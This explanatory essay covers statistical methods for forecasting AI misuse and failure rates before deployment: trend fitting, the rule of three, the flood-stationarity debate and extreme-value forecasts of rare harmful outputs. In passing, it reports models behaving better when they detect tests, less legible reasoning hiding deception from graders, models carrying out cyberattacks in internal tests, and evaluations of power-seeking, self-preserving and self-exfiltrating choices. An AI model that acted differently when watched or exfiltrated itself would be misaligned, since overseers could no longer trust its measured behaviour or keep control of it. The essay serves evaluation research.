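# Trend and non-stationarity in pre-deployment risk estimates for AI capabilities and misuse

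## What a pre-deployment risk estimate assumes about the future

A pre-deployment risk estimate states, before an AI model is released, how capable of harm the model is or how often harm will occur once people use it. Developers produce most of these estimates, and outside evaluators produce some. They mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The harms range from a model misleading its user about what it has done to a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's network. Release can happen in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three (sandboxed research, use by the company's own employees, and access for outsiders), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. At every stage, the estimate uses the results of past tests to describe a period that has not begun. Whoever makes the estimate must therefore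 assume either that the measured level or rate will hold, or that it is changing and will keep changing in some known way.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm before they put a model on the market. They may express the result as a word such as "moderate", as a cell in a matrix, or as a range of percentages and euros. The format affects how easily the estimate can be checked later. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for numbers partly for this reason in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If a risk model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly harm figures show no effect, reviewers can look for the mistake, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to refute.

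### A level and a rate

A capability level describes what a model can do when testers try hard to make it do it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk, for instance, covers a model that can automate a whole cyber operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A rate is how often something happens in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated rates at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then labelled the replies, and the share with a given fault served as the forecast of that fault's rate after release.

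A model may be able to write working ransomware and almost never do so, because few people ask and it refuses most of those who do. In its summary of the simulation method, OpenAI recommends targeted tests for rare, severe dangers and simulation for the range of problems likely in ordinary traffic, which seems right. But neither method measures harm. Murray and colleagues call capabilities "only the source of risk", and estimating harm from them requires several more quantities.

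### The factors of expected harm

Expected harm over some period is a product of four terms:

$$E[H] = V \times a \times p \times h$$

Here $V$ is the volume of use, $a$ the share of uses that are harmful attempts, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ the harm per success. In an invented example, a model handles 100 million conversations a month, and one in 100,000 is a harmful attempt, which makes 1,000 attempts. If 2% of them succeed and each success causes $50,000 of harm, the expected harm from the 20 successes is $1 million a month.

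Published risk models cut the same product in different places. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, merge $V$ and $a$ into one yearly number of attempts. A companion study to the methodology above, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, builds that number from the count of attackers and the attempts each makes per year. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, let the chance of success depend on effort:

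$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

In this version, $a$ is the expected number of attempts, whereas the corresponding term in the four-term product is a share. The damage per success is $D$, the chance of success for someone who invests time $t$ is $p(t)$, and the distribution of the time that attackers invest is $f(t)$.

Clymer and colleagues also state where each input comes from. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the time attackers will spend. Capability tests help them judge how much a model without safeguards would raise the chance of success. A red team, paid by the developer to get round the safeguards, measures how much time the safeguards add to an attack. So testing informs $p$, and nearly everything else comes from judgement or outside statistics.

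Even $p$ is only partly measured by safety testing. In reports from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical-weapons requests at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Breaking a safeguard is only one step toward a weapon. Anterola and colleagues express the probability that a cyberattack succeeds as the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. A modest upward trend in capability can therefore produce a steep one in successful attacks. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the whole attack works 3.1% of the time, but if each step works 60% of the time, the whole attack works 7.8% of the time.

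The untested inputs are also the least certain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for the world's yearly cyber damage without AI, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how AI would change each factor in one attack scenario, the answers varied far more for quantities (attackers, attempts, damage) than for probabilities.

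Leaving some factors untested matters more because a model's release can change them. AI makes some attacks cheaper, so more people may attempt them, and more often. Murray and colleagues found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven of nine cyber scenarios, and that no single one of the four factors in their model accounted for most of the increase. They call the results tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But if the pattern is even roughly right, an evaluator who measures $p$ carefully and reuses last year's number of attackers will miss a good part of AI's effect on risk.

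### Constant rates, changing rates and forecasts

A rate of events per unit of use or time is stationary if it does not change over the period in question. For example, if a chatbot's underlying rate of giving dangerous chemical advice is stationary and is 3 per million conversations in March, it is still 3 per million in June. The observed counts still vary by chance. If 20 events are expected each month, there might be 15 in one month and 26 in another.

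A non-stationary rate changes over the period. It may drift as users learn which phrasings a model fails to refuse, or jump when someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) on a popular forum. It may also vary with the time of year, as requests for help cheating on homework presumably do.

A persistence forecast, the simplest kind, assumes that the next value will equal the last observed one. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with one, testing whether it could beat the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common in the new model as in the old. A trend-inclusive projection instead extends an estimated rate of change. For example, if the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every six months, the projection is that it will double again in the next six. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of change,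 after which the old trend no longer predicts new values. In the same example, a doubling time that fell to three months and stayed there would be a break, while one surprisingly strong model followed by a return to the old trend would not. Anterola and colleagues use this idea in their proposed threshold for automated AI research, which involves measuring progress, fitting a baseline trend, and checking whether a new model departs from it.

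Researchers can test a forecasting method with a backtest or a prospective forecast. In a backtest, they apply the method to past data that they withheld from it, as Williams and colleagues did with three earlier ChatGPT models whose behaviour after release was already on record. In a prospective forecast, they fix their predictions before they know the outcome. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, freezing their predictions before they looked at the production measurements. However, those predictions included a change to the simulation software that the team made after the model's release. The test is still much stronger than a backtest because nobody had seen the results, but it is slightly weaker than a forecast published before launch.

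### What can change after the test

Some of the change is in the model itself. Developers edit a deployed model's standing instructions, connect it to new tools and patch its safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. They caution that changes to the instructions and other adjustments complicate this comparison. Even so, the finding counts against assuming that a released model has one fixed rate.

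The model can also stay exactly as it was while the rate moves, because people ask different things. Two terms make this precise. The query distribution is the mix of requests a model receives, with their relative frequencies. The elicitation probability, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is the probability that one given query, sampled once, produces the behaviour of concern. The overall rate is the average of the second over the first:

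$$r = \sum_x D(x)\, p(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of query $x$ in the traffic and $p(x)$ its elicitation probability. If 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the rest have none, the rate is one in 100,000. Let that 1% grow to 3% and the rate triples, with no change to the model at all. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools and the seasons among the things that shift the mix.

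Models of cyber risk built on past data go out of date quickly because attackers adapt to new defences, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). Clymer and colleagues add that release exposes a model to far more people than any red team includes, and that a jailbreak found by a harmless tinkerer works just as well for a malicious user. Their formula nonetheless assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly over time. This is an explicit assumption of stationarity, which few risk estimates state. They say that some of their assumptions are false and that a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by entering more attempts than anyone expects.

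The accuracy of the measurements can also change between model generations. When Williams and colleagues asked a detector model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.4% of those from ordinary ChatGPT traffic. If models behave better when they notice a test, and newer models notice more often, measured misbehaviour will fall from one generation to the next even if actual misbehaviour does not. Graders often detect deception by reading a model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly. A grader that missed more deception each year would produce a downward trend even if the actual rate stayed the same.

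### More use and a higher rate

In the earlier invented example, a model receives 1,000 harmful attempts a month, and 20 succeed. Successes would rise to 40 if the model's use doubled and nothing else changed, or if use stayed flat and the chance of success doubled from 2% to 4%. Someone who counts only incidents cannot tell these cases apart. But in the first case the rate per conversation has not changed, so the pre-release estimate of that rate is still correct, while in the second case it no longer is.

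Growth in use alone can add a lot of risk. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million queries. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing it at all, while 10 million queries in deployment will produce about ten cases. Jones and colleagues isolate this effect by assuming that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that a beta test can help match the two distributions but does not account for changes over time.

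Whether the rate or the total matters depends on the decision. A user, or an engineer comparing two models, needs the rate. A limit on yearly harm to society, such as the threshold in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, applies to the total, so a developer can breach it at a constant rate if use grows enough. In that case the old safeguards are no longer good enough for the new volume, whereas a rising rate is a reason to check what has changed in the model, the safeguards or the attackers.

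The two causes usually occur together. New customers rarely resemble the first ones, so growth in $V$ usually changes the query distribution, and with it the rate. Separating the two causes requires counts of both uses and incidents, and outsiders often have only the incident count.

### Ignoring a trend and inventing one

A developer who assumes a constant rate will understate the risk if the true rate is rising and overstate it if the true rate is falling, for example because engineers patch jailbreaks faster than attackers find new ones. Projecting a trend can also overstate or understate the risk if the trend never existed or has since ended.

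Chance easily produces apparent trends. If nothing is changing, four successive monthly figures have a 1 in 24 chance of landing in rising order. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a developer tracking that many should expect nearly one of them to rise steadily by chance over any four months. Real trends that have ended are harder to guard against, because the data that would reveal the change arrive only after it happens.

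Understating a severe risk can do more harm than overstating it, because developers may release a model without the safeguards it needs. But Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily. The European Commission's code leans towards accounting for future changes. When signatories decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for changes and uncertainty in the sources of the risk, in the assessment and in how well the safeguards work. The code's examples include capability gains after the assessment and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The margin must be "appropriate", but signatories choose its size.

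In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its risk level for AI systems tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", as reported in SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests. The new rating alone does not show whether the danger had grown since the previous estimate or the earlier estimate was too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations that fit either explanation: capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

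## What a trend does to a rate estimate

The simplest estimate of a rate comes from a test in which the harmful event never happened. Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model through 100,000 simulated conversations and the model never hands over working malware. The true rate could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily miss a sample of that size. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a constant average rate. If the test should produce $\mu$ events on average, the chance of seeing exactly $k$ is

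$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}$$

If $\mu$ is the expected number of cases in a test, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\mu}$, which falls to 5% when $\mu$ is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3 per 100,000, at least 95% of tests with 100,000 trials would turn up a case. So when such a test finds none, 3 per 100,000 is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

If no events occur in $n$ trials, the bound is about $3/n$, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. They stated it for series of more than 30 patients. One event would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$, and two to $6.3/n$.

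### Where the constant rate comes in

The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a business statistics textbook. But $3/n$ still bounds the average rate in the test if some conversations are riskier than others, because the chance of seeing no events is never higher than it would be if every conversation had the average risk. The assumption of constant probability matters when the developer applies the bound to future conversations.

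The bound assumes that the test conversations are independent of each other. If the developer produced the 100,000 conversations by running 1,000 scripts 100 times each, getting nearly identical results from each script, the bound is closer to 3 per 1,000.

An upper bound is also not a best guess, and multiplying several 95% bounds together gives a result much more pessimistic than a 95% bound, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. For example, two independent quantities both exceed their 95% bounds only once in 400 cases. This is a problem for estimates of expected harm, which multiply at least four uncertain terms.

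### A rate that grows

Let the rate at time $t$ after release be

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 \, 2^{t/d}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the rate at release and $d$ the doubling time. The expected number of events up to time $T$ is the area under this curve:

$$\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt = \frac{\lambda_0 d}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/d} - 1\right)$$

The constant-rate estimate for the same period is $\lambda_0 T$. Dividing one by the other shows how far the constant-rate estimate falls short:

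| Change in the rate | Rate after 12 months, relative to release | Events over 12 months, relative to the constant-rate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Halves every 4 months | 0.13 | 0.42 |

If the model handles 10 million conversations a month and the true rate at release is 3 events per 100,000 conversations, a constant rate gives 3,600 events over the year. The total rises to about 12,100 if the rate doubles every four months, or about 6,900 if it doubles every seven months. Researchers have reported similar doubling times for AI capabilities, though harm need not grow as fast as capability.

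Most of the extra events come late. With a four-month doubling time, 57% of the year's events fall in the last four months, so an early check may not reveal the growth. For a rarer harm that starts at 3 events a month, the constant-rate estimate after four months is 12 events, while the growing rate gives about 17. But a constant rate produces 17 or more events about one time in ten, so a reviewer who saw 17 would have little reason to reject a constant rate. By the end of the year, the constant-rate estimate is 36 and the growing rate gives about 121, a difference that is clear without a statistical test.

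### Fitting a trend to ten events

It might seem that developers should therefore fit a trend to whatever incidents they have. Suppose that a developer records 2, 3 and 5 incidents in the first three months after release. The usual model for growing counts is log-linear:

$$\ln \mu_t = a + bt$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the expected count in month $t$, and the slope $b$ is the monthly growth in its logarithm. The best-fitting slope is about 0.47, at which the expected count grows by 59% a month and doubles in about six weeks. But the slope's standard error is about 0.41, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to 1.27 and includes zero growth. That range extends from incidents halving every two months to doubling every two and a half weeks.

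Projecting the trend forward makes this uncertainty much larger. For month nine, six months after the last count, the fitted trend gives 81 incidents, with a 95% interval for the expected count from less than one to about 18,000, which is too wide to be useful. The constant-rate model gives 3.3 incidents a month, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.1, which is far too narrow if the rate is growing.

With ten times as many incidents (20, 30 and 50), the slope would be the same but its standard error would shrink to 0.13, leaving little doubt about the growth.

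### Bias against variance

A constant-rate forecast is biased if the rate is changing, so it misses in the same direction no matter how much data it uses. A trend forecast removes that bias if the trend is real and continues, but it has higher variance because chance fluctuations in the data change the slope of the fitted line. Both contribute to a forecast's expected squared error, which is its squared bias plus its variance.

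Consider a forecast of the logarithm of the rate, $h$ months from the middle of the data. If the true slope is $b$, the constant-rate forecast has a bias of about $bh$. The trend forecast has no such bias but adds a variance of about $s^2h^2$, where $s$ is the standard error of the slope. Both forecasts share the uncertainty about the average level, which cancels. So fitting a trend pays, on average, only if

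$$|b| > s$$

This condition does not depend on the horizon $h$, because forecasting further ahead increases both kinds of error by the same factor and so doesn't change which is larger.

In the example, the slope's standard error $s$ is 0.41 a month, while a four-month doubling time means a slope of only 0.17. A developer with about ten incidents would therefore forecast better by assuming a constant rate, even though the true rate is growing. For the slope to reach twice its standard error, the developer would need about 200 incidents within three months. A longer observation period helps more than a larger number of incidents, since about 15 would be enough if they were spread over a year.

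Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which a safety team may not want. The team could keep the constant rate as its central forecast and set its upper bound high enough to allow for growth. It could also use outside information about the slope. If experience with similar models suggests 0.17 with a standard error of 0.10, combining this with the ten incidents gives 0.19 with almost the same standard error. The ten incidents hardly change the estimate, so the quality of the forecast depends on whether the earlier models were similar.

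### Clusters and tests for trend

Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson model allows (overdispersion). One cause is clustering, as when someone posts a jailbreak and fifty people try it the same week. If the variance of the monthly counts is three times their mean, the standard error in the example grows from 0.41 to 0.71.

Clustering weakens the rule of three as well. In the negative binomial model, a common choice for clustered counts, the variance can reach or exceed $\mu + \mu^2$. When it equals $\mu + \mu^2$, the chance of seeing no events is $1/(1+\mu)$, which falls to 5% only when $\mu$ reaches 19. A test of 100,000 conversations with no events would then be consistent with a rate as high as 19 per 100,000.

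The likelihood-ratio test for a trend compares how probable the data are under the best constant rate and under the best trend. For 2, 3 and 5 incidents it gives a p-value of about 0.24, meaning that a constant rate would produce at least this much apparent trend about a quarter of the time. The Laplace test uses the times of the events. If the rate is constant, their average should lie near the middle of the period, and growth pulls it later:

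$$U = \frac{\bar{t} - T/2}{T\sqrt{1/(12n)}}$$

Here $\bar t$ is the average event time, $T$ the length of the period and $n$ the number of events. If each incident falls in the middle of its month, $U$ is about 1.1, well below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96.

These results don't show that the rate is constant. If incidents were doubling every four months, a test on about ten incidents over three months would detect the growth only about 7% of the time.

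### Scoring the forecasts

Evaluators can also choose between the two kinds of forecast by scoring them against later data. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast assigned to the outcome, so lower is better. In the example, the constant-rate model forecasts 3.3 incidents for month four and the trend model forecasts 7.9. If 4 incidents occur, the constant-rate model scores 1.7 and the trend model scores 2.8. If 8 occur, the scores are 4.3 and 2.0. One month is weak evidence, so evaluators average the score over many forecasts.

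Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast intervals, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Checking it takes many forecasts, because a method whose intervals really cover only 80% of outcomes will still cover ten out of ten about one time in nine. Very wide intervals also score well on coverage, since an interval from less than one to 18,000 would almost certainly contain the outcome. The log score penalises such a forecast for spreading its probability so thinly.

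Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin (2025), in *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall*, compared models with and without a trend, using each year's heaviest daily rainfall at 181 stations on the western Gulf Coast of the United States. They fitted the models to alternate years and tested them on the other years using a log score, where lower is better. A constant model that shared information between neighbouring stations scored 1.932. A model that fitted a separate trend at each station scored 1.990, and a trend model that shared information between stations scored 1.950.

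Sharing information made up for most of the harm from the extra variance, but the trend model still only roughly matched the constant model overall. It did slightly better on the most extreme rainfall, which matters most to engineers. The test was also fairly easy, because the years left out lay between the years used for fitting, so it required no extrapolation.

### The dispute over floods

Engineers who design dams and drains traditionally assume that the distribution of floods will stay the same. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) defended the claim, which seven of them had made in 2008, that climate change had made this assumption untenable. They argue that a warmer atmosphere holds more water, so the water cycle must be changing, even where the change is still too small to distinguish from natural variation in the records. Dams last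 for decades and the change is growing, so planners cannot assume that it will stay negligible. They therefore worry about false negatives, where a test misses a real trend.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, re-examined three American rivers that earlier work had described with models that change over time. They found that the extra uncertainty in such models can cancel their advantages. A trend model assumes that its pattern of change will hold for the whole life of the structure being designed, so they want a well-defined mechanism behind that pattern. When analysts infer the pattern only from the flood record, the choice of model adds another source of error, and a wrong choice can give physically impossible results. In those cases, Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend using a constant model and reporting its uncertainty honestly.

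Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, would use a model that changes over time when they have data on how the catchment has changed, such as the growth of its urban area. Otherwise, they would treat the unknown changes as random. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, discuss long-term persistence, the tendency of wet years to follow wet years and dry years to follow dry ones. A process with this tendency can appear to have a trend for decades even though its long-run distribution stays the same.

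The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Milly and colleagues accept that extra parameters add variance, and they want estimates that combine flood records with climate theory, models and expert opinion, rather than trends estimated from the records alone. They also observe that some critics would keep the constant model but widen its uncertainty to allow for climate change, which is a way of letting the distribution change.

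Milly and colleagues show that when there is good reason to expect a rate to change, failing to detect a trend does not justify assuming the rate is constant. Their argument does not show which trend to use, and they say that nobody has yet found a suitable successor to stationarity. Serinaldi and Kilsby show that a trend inferred only from a short record may forecast worse than no trend, though this does not mean the rate is constant.

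The largest direct test, described in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, supports the critics. It fitted models to the first half of 1,250 American river records and predicted the second half. Overall, constant models predicted best, and extending the fitted trend was rarely the best choice. But where people had physically changed the watershed, a third method was clearly best, which fits a trend to the past and then holds the latest fitted level constant. In the earlier example of 2, 3 and 5 incidents, this method would forecast 4.9 incidents a month, compared with 3.3 from the plain average and 81 in month nine from the extended trend.

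Analysts can also average several models instead of choosing one. *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* (2017) describes averaging constant and changing models of coastal flooding, with weights that depend on how well each fits. Two of the trend models received weights of roughly 20 to 30% each. At Delfzijl in the Netherlands, estimates of the water level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year ranged from 412 to 490 cm, depending on which 30 years of data were used. The uncertainty interval for even the best-measured 30 years was 146 cm wide, so these differences may not reflect a real change in flood risk.

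A well-understood trend in a cause may also fail to appear in its effect. Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier (2018) report that extreme rainfall had increased but did not seem to have made observed floods larger. Some of the studies they cite found more decreases than increases in flood size. Similarly, more capable AI models could make attacks easier without a matching rise in successful attacks, for instance if defenders also improve.

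Constant models have a good record in hydrology, but that record does not carry over directly to AI, where trends can be much faster. Lu and colleagues estimate that the heaviest rainfall on the Gulf Coast grew by 10 to 35% in about 80 years. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by about 41% in two months. By the condition $|b| > s$, a trend that fast can be worth fitting after a much shorter record, if there are enough events and the growth continues.

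### Forecasting cyber-attack rates

In *Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values*, Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016) applied extreme-value theory, which is also used for floods, to cyber attacks, which are closer to the harms that concern AI evaluators. Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations, and Jones and colleagues apply it to the outputs of language models. Zhan, Xu and Xu recorded hourly attacks on a honeypot during five periods in 2010 and 2011. A honeypot is a set of decoy computers with no legitimate users, so they could count every incoming connection as an attack.

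For each period, a generalised Pareto distribution was fitted to the hourly counts above a high threshold. Its scale parameter sets the typical size of the excess over the threshold, and its shape parameter controls how often very large values occur. The constant model kept both parameters fixed over time, while three alternatives let the scale, the shape or both change.

The constant model fitted two periods, and the other three needed a changing scale. Zhan and colleagues then forecast the size of the extreme attack rates in each of the last five days of each period, one day ahead:

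| Period | Length in days | Model that fitted | Forecast level, attacks per hour | Observed daily peaks, attacks per hour | Forecast passed their test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 47 | Changing | 76,000–82,000 | 53,000–83,000 | Yes |
| II | 18 | Changing | 61,000–64,000 | 38,000–102,000 | Yes |
| III | 54 | Constant | 33,000 | 21,000–92,000 | Yes |
| IV | 21 | Changing | 29,000–31,000 | 6,000–23,000 | No |
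| V | 80 | Constant | 40,000–46,000 | 102,000–120,000 | No |

The forecast level is the expected size of an extreme hour, not of the daily peak. The test is lenient, because it passed Period III even though one day's peak was almost three times the forecast. Two of the five forecasts still failed, one from each kind of period. In Period V, the constant model had fitted the extremes of the whole 80 days, yet the forecasts were less than half the observed peak on each of the last five days, so a good fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast even one day ahead. Zhan and colleagues also found that the models that forecast best were simpler than those that fitted best, as the bias-variance argument suggests.

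The errors of their separate models for ordinary hourly counts can grow quickly with the forecast horizon. In Period I, the total error was 14% of the attacks when they forecast one hour ahead and 30% at ten hours. In Period IV, it rose from 34% to 115%. These figures are weak evidence about yearly trends in successful attacks, because they cover a few weeks of connections to decoy computers, and most of those connections would have done no harm.

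## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from small tests

If a model fails none of 1,000 test queries, the rule of three only bounds its failure rate at about 3 per 1,000, which would allow 3 million failures over a billion queries. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, learn more from a test of that size by using extreme-value theory to extrapolate to a larger number of queries. Zhan, Xu and Xu also use extreme-value theory with their honeypots, but they extrapolate to a later date.

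### From ten scores to a forecast

A single reply either shows the harmful behaviour or doesn't, so 1,000 harmless replies give no indication of which queries were more likely to produce it. The probability that a query produces the behaviour, called its elicitation probability, can still differ enormously between those queries.

If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the evaluator can calculate its elicitation probability without sampling any replies. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence. The evaluator can calculate even a probability of one in 100 million with a single pass through the model. If any harmful answer counts, the evaluator has to sample many replies to each query and count the harmful ones.

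Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has −1.5 and 50% has 0.4. Since the score can take any value, every point on a line extended through the scores converts back into a valid probability.

Let $S(\psi)$, the survival probability, be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent scores follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the logarithm of the survival probability is nearly linear among the highest scores:

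$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Their argument for this type is partly an analogy with how regularly a language model's errors shrink as its training grows. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it.

To fit the line, they use only the ten highest scores. The $i$-th highest of $m$ scores has an estimated survival probability of $i/(m+1)$, and ordinary least squares gives $a$, which is negative, and $b$. Setting the survival probability to $1/n$ then gives the score that one query in $n$ should exceed:

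$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three measures of deployment risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries in deployment. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply if the model answers each query once:

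$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

In an invented example, a developer scores 1,000 queries and fits a line on which one query in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The score rises by 0.69 between these two points, and the line adds the same amount for each further tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Score that one query in this many exceeds | Worst-query risk | Aggregate risk |
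|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.000001% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | −1.53 | 1% | 6% |
| 100,000 | −0.83 | 10% | 44% |

A test that sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful replies. Yet the forecast for 100,000 queries is a 44% chance of at least one. This is well above the worst-query risk of 10%, because many queries with smaller probabilities add to the total. The behaviour frequency is one in 100,000 for a threshold of 10%, and about one in 5 million for a threshold of 50%.

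### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a model trained without refusals write 100,000 queries on each. They removed any query that contained a keyword from the answer and divided the rest into evaluation and deployment sets. They ran both sets on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

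They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. They measured error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low:

| Quantity forecast | Queries in the evaluation set | Queries in deployment | Average error, tail line | Average error, log-normal |
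|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100–1,000 | Not applicable | 0.8 | 3.7 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, equivalent to a factor of 50. The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest missed by at least a factor of 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average gap between forecast and actual probability was less than two percentage points. A forecast of one in 10 billion when the truth is one in a million is off by a factor of 10,000, but the difference matters only in a very large deployment.

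The paper's introduction reports a better result for one setting. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The detailed results cover evaluation sets of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 queries, but not 900. In those results, the error in worst-query risk fell by 0.68 as the evaluation set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

The tail line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so the tail line tends to overestimate the risk.

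For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the tail line's error, which suggests that much of the error came from the random choice of queries. The log-normal baseline's error barely fell with averaging and grew with larger evaluation sets, so its main problem is bias.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test that sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those containing the keyword. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 1.5 (0.17 on a log10 scale). The error was a factor of 3 (0.47) when they instead assumed, much as a persistence forecast does, that the highest probability in deployment would equal the highest in the evaluation set.

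They also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating actions in multiple-choice questions. (Self-exfiltration means a model moves its own weights or other important information outside the developer's control.) The average error in worst-query risk was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. These errors rose to 14 and 18 points when no instructions in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer the likelier one. Developers most need a forecast in that case, because testing has not yet revealed a problem.

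### When the highest scores mislead

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the same method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

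They trace such errors to several causes. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that forecasts tended to err on the side of caution. The tail may also curve, making the forecast too high if the scores approach a ceiling and too low if they rise faster than the line.

The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of query that the test misses. Suppose that one query in 50,000 uses an unusual and effective jailbreak. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 will include about two. If the test misses the jailbreak, its ten highest scores come only from ordinary queries, and no line through them can predict the jailbreak. This can happen even if the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

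Schwarzer and Niekum also found that, in natural data, forecasts were too high on average for four of five other scores, including reply length and toxicity. For one score based on offensive words, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as the test were too low on average when the test had 1,000 prompts, but too high when it had 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that the method will overestimate the risk.

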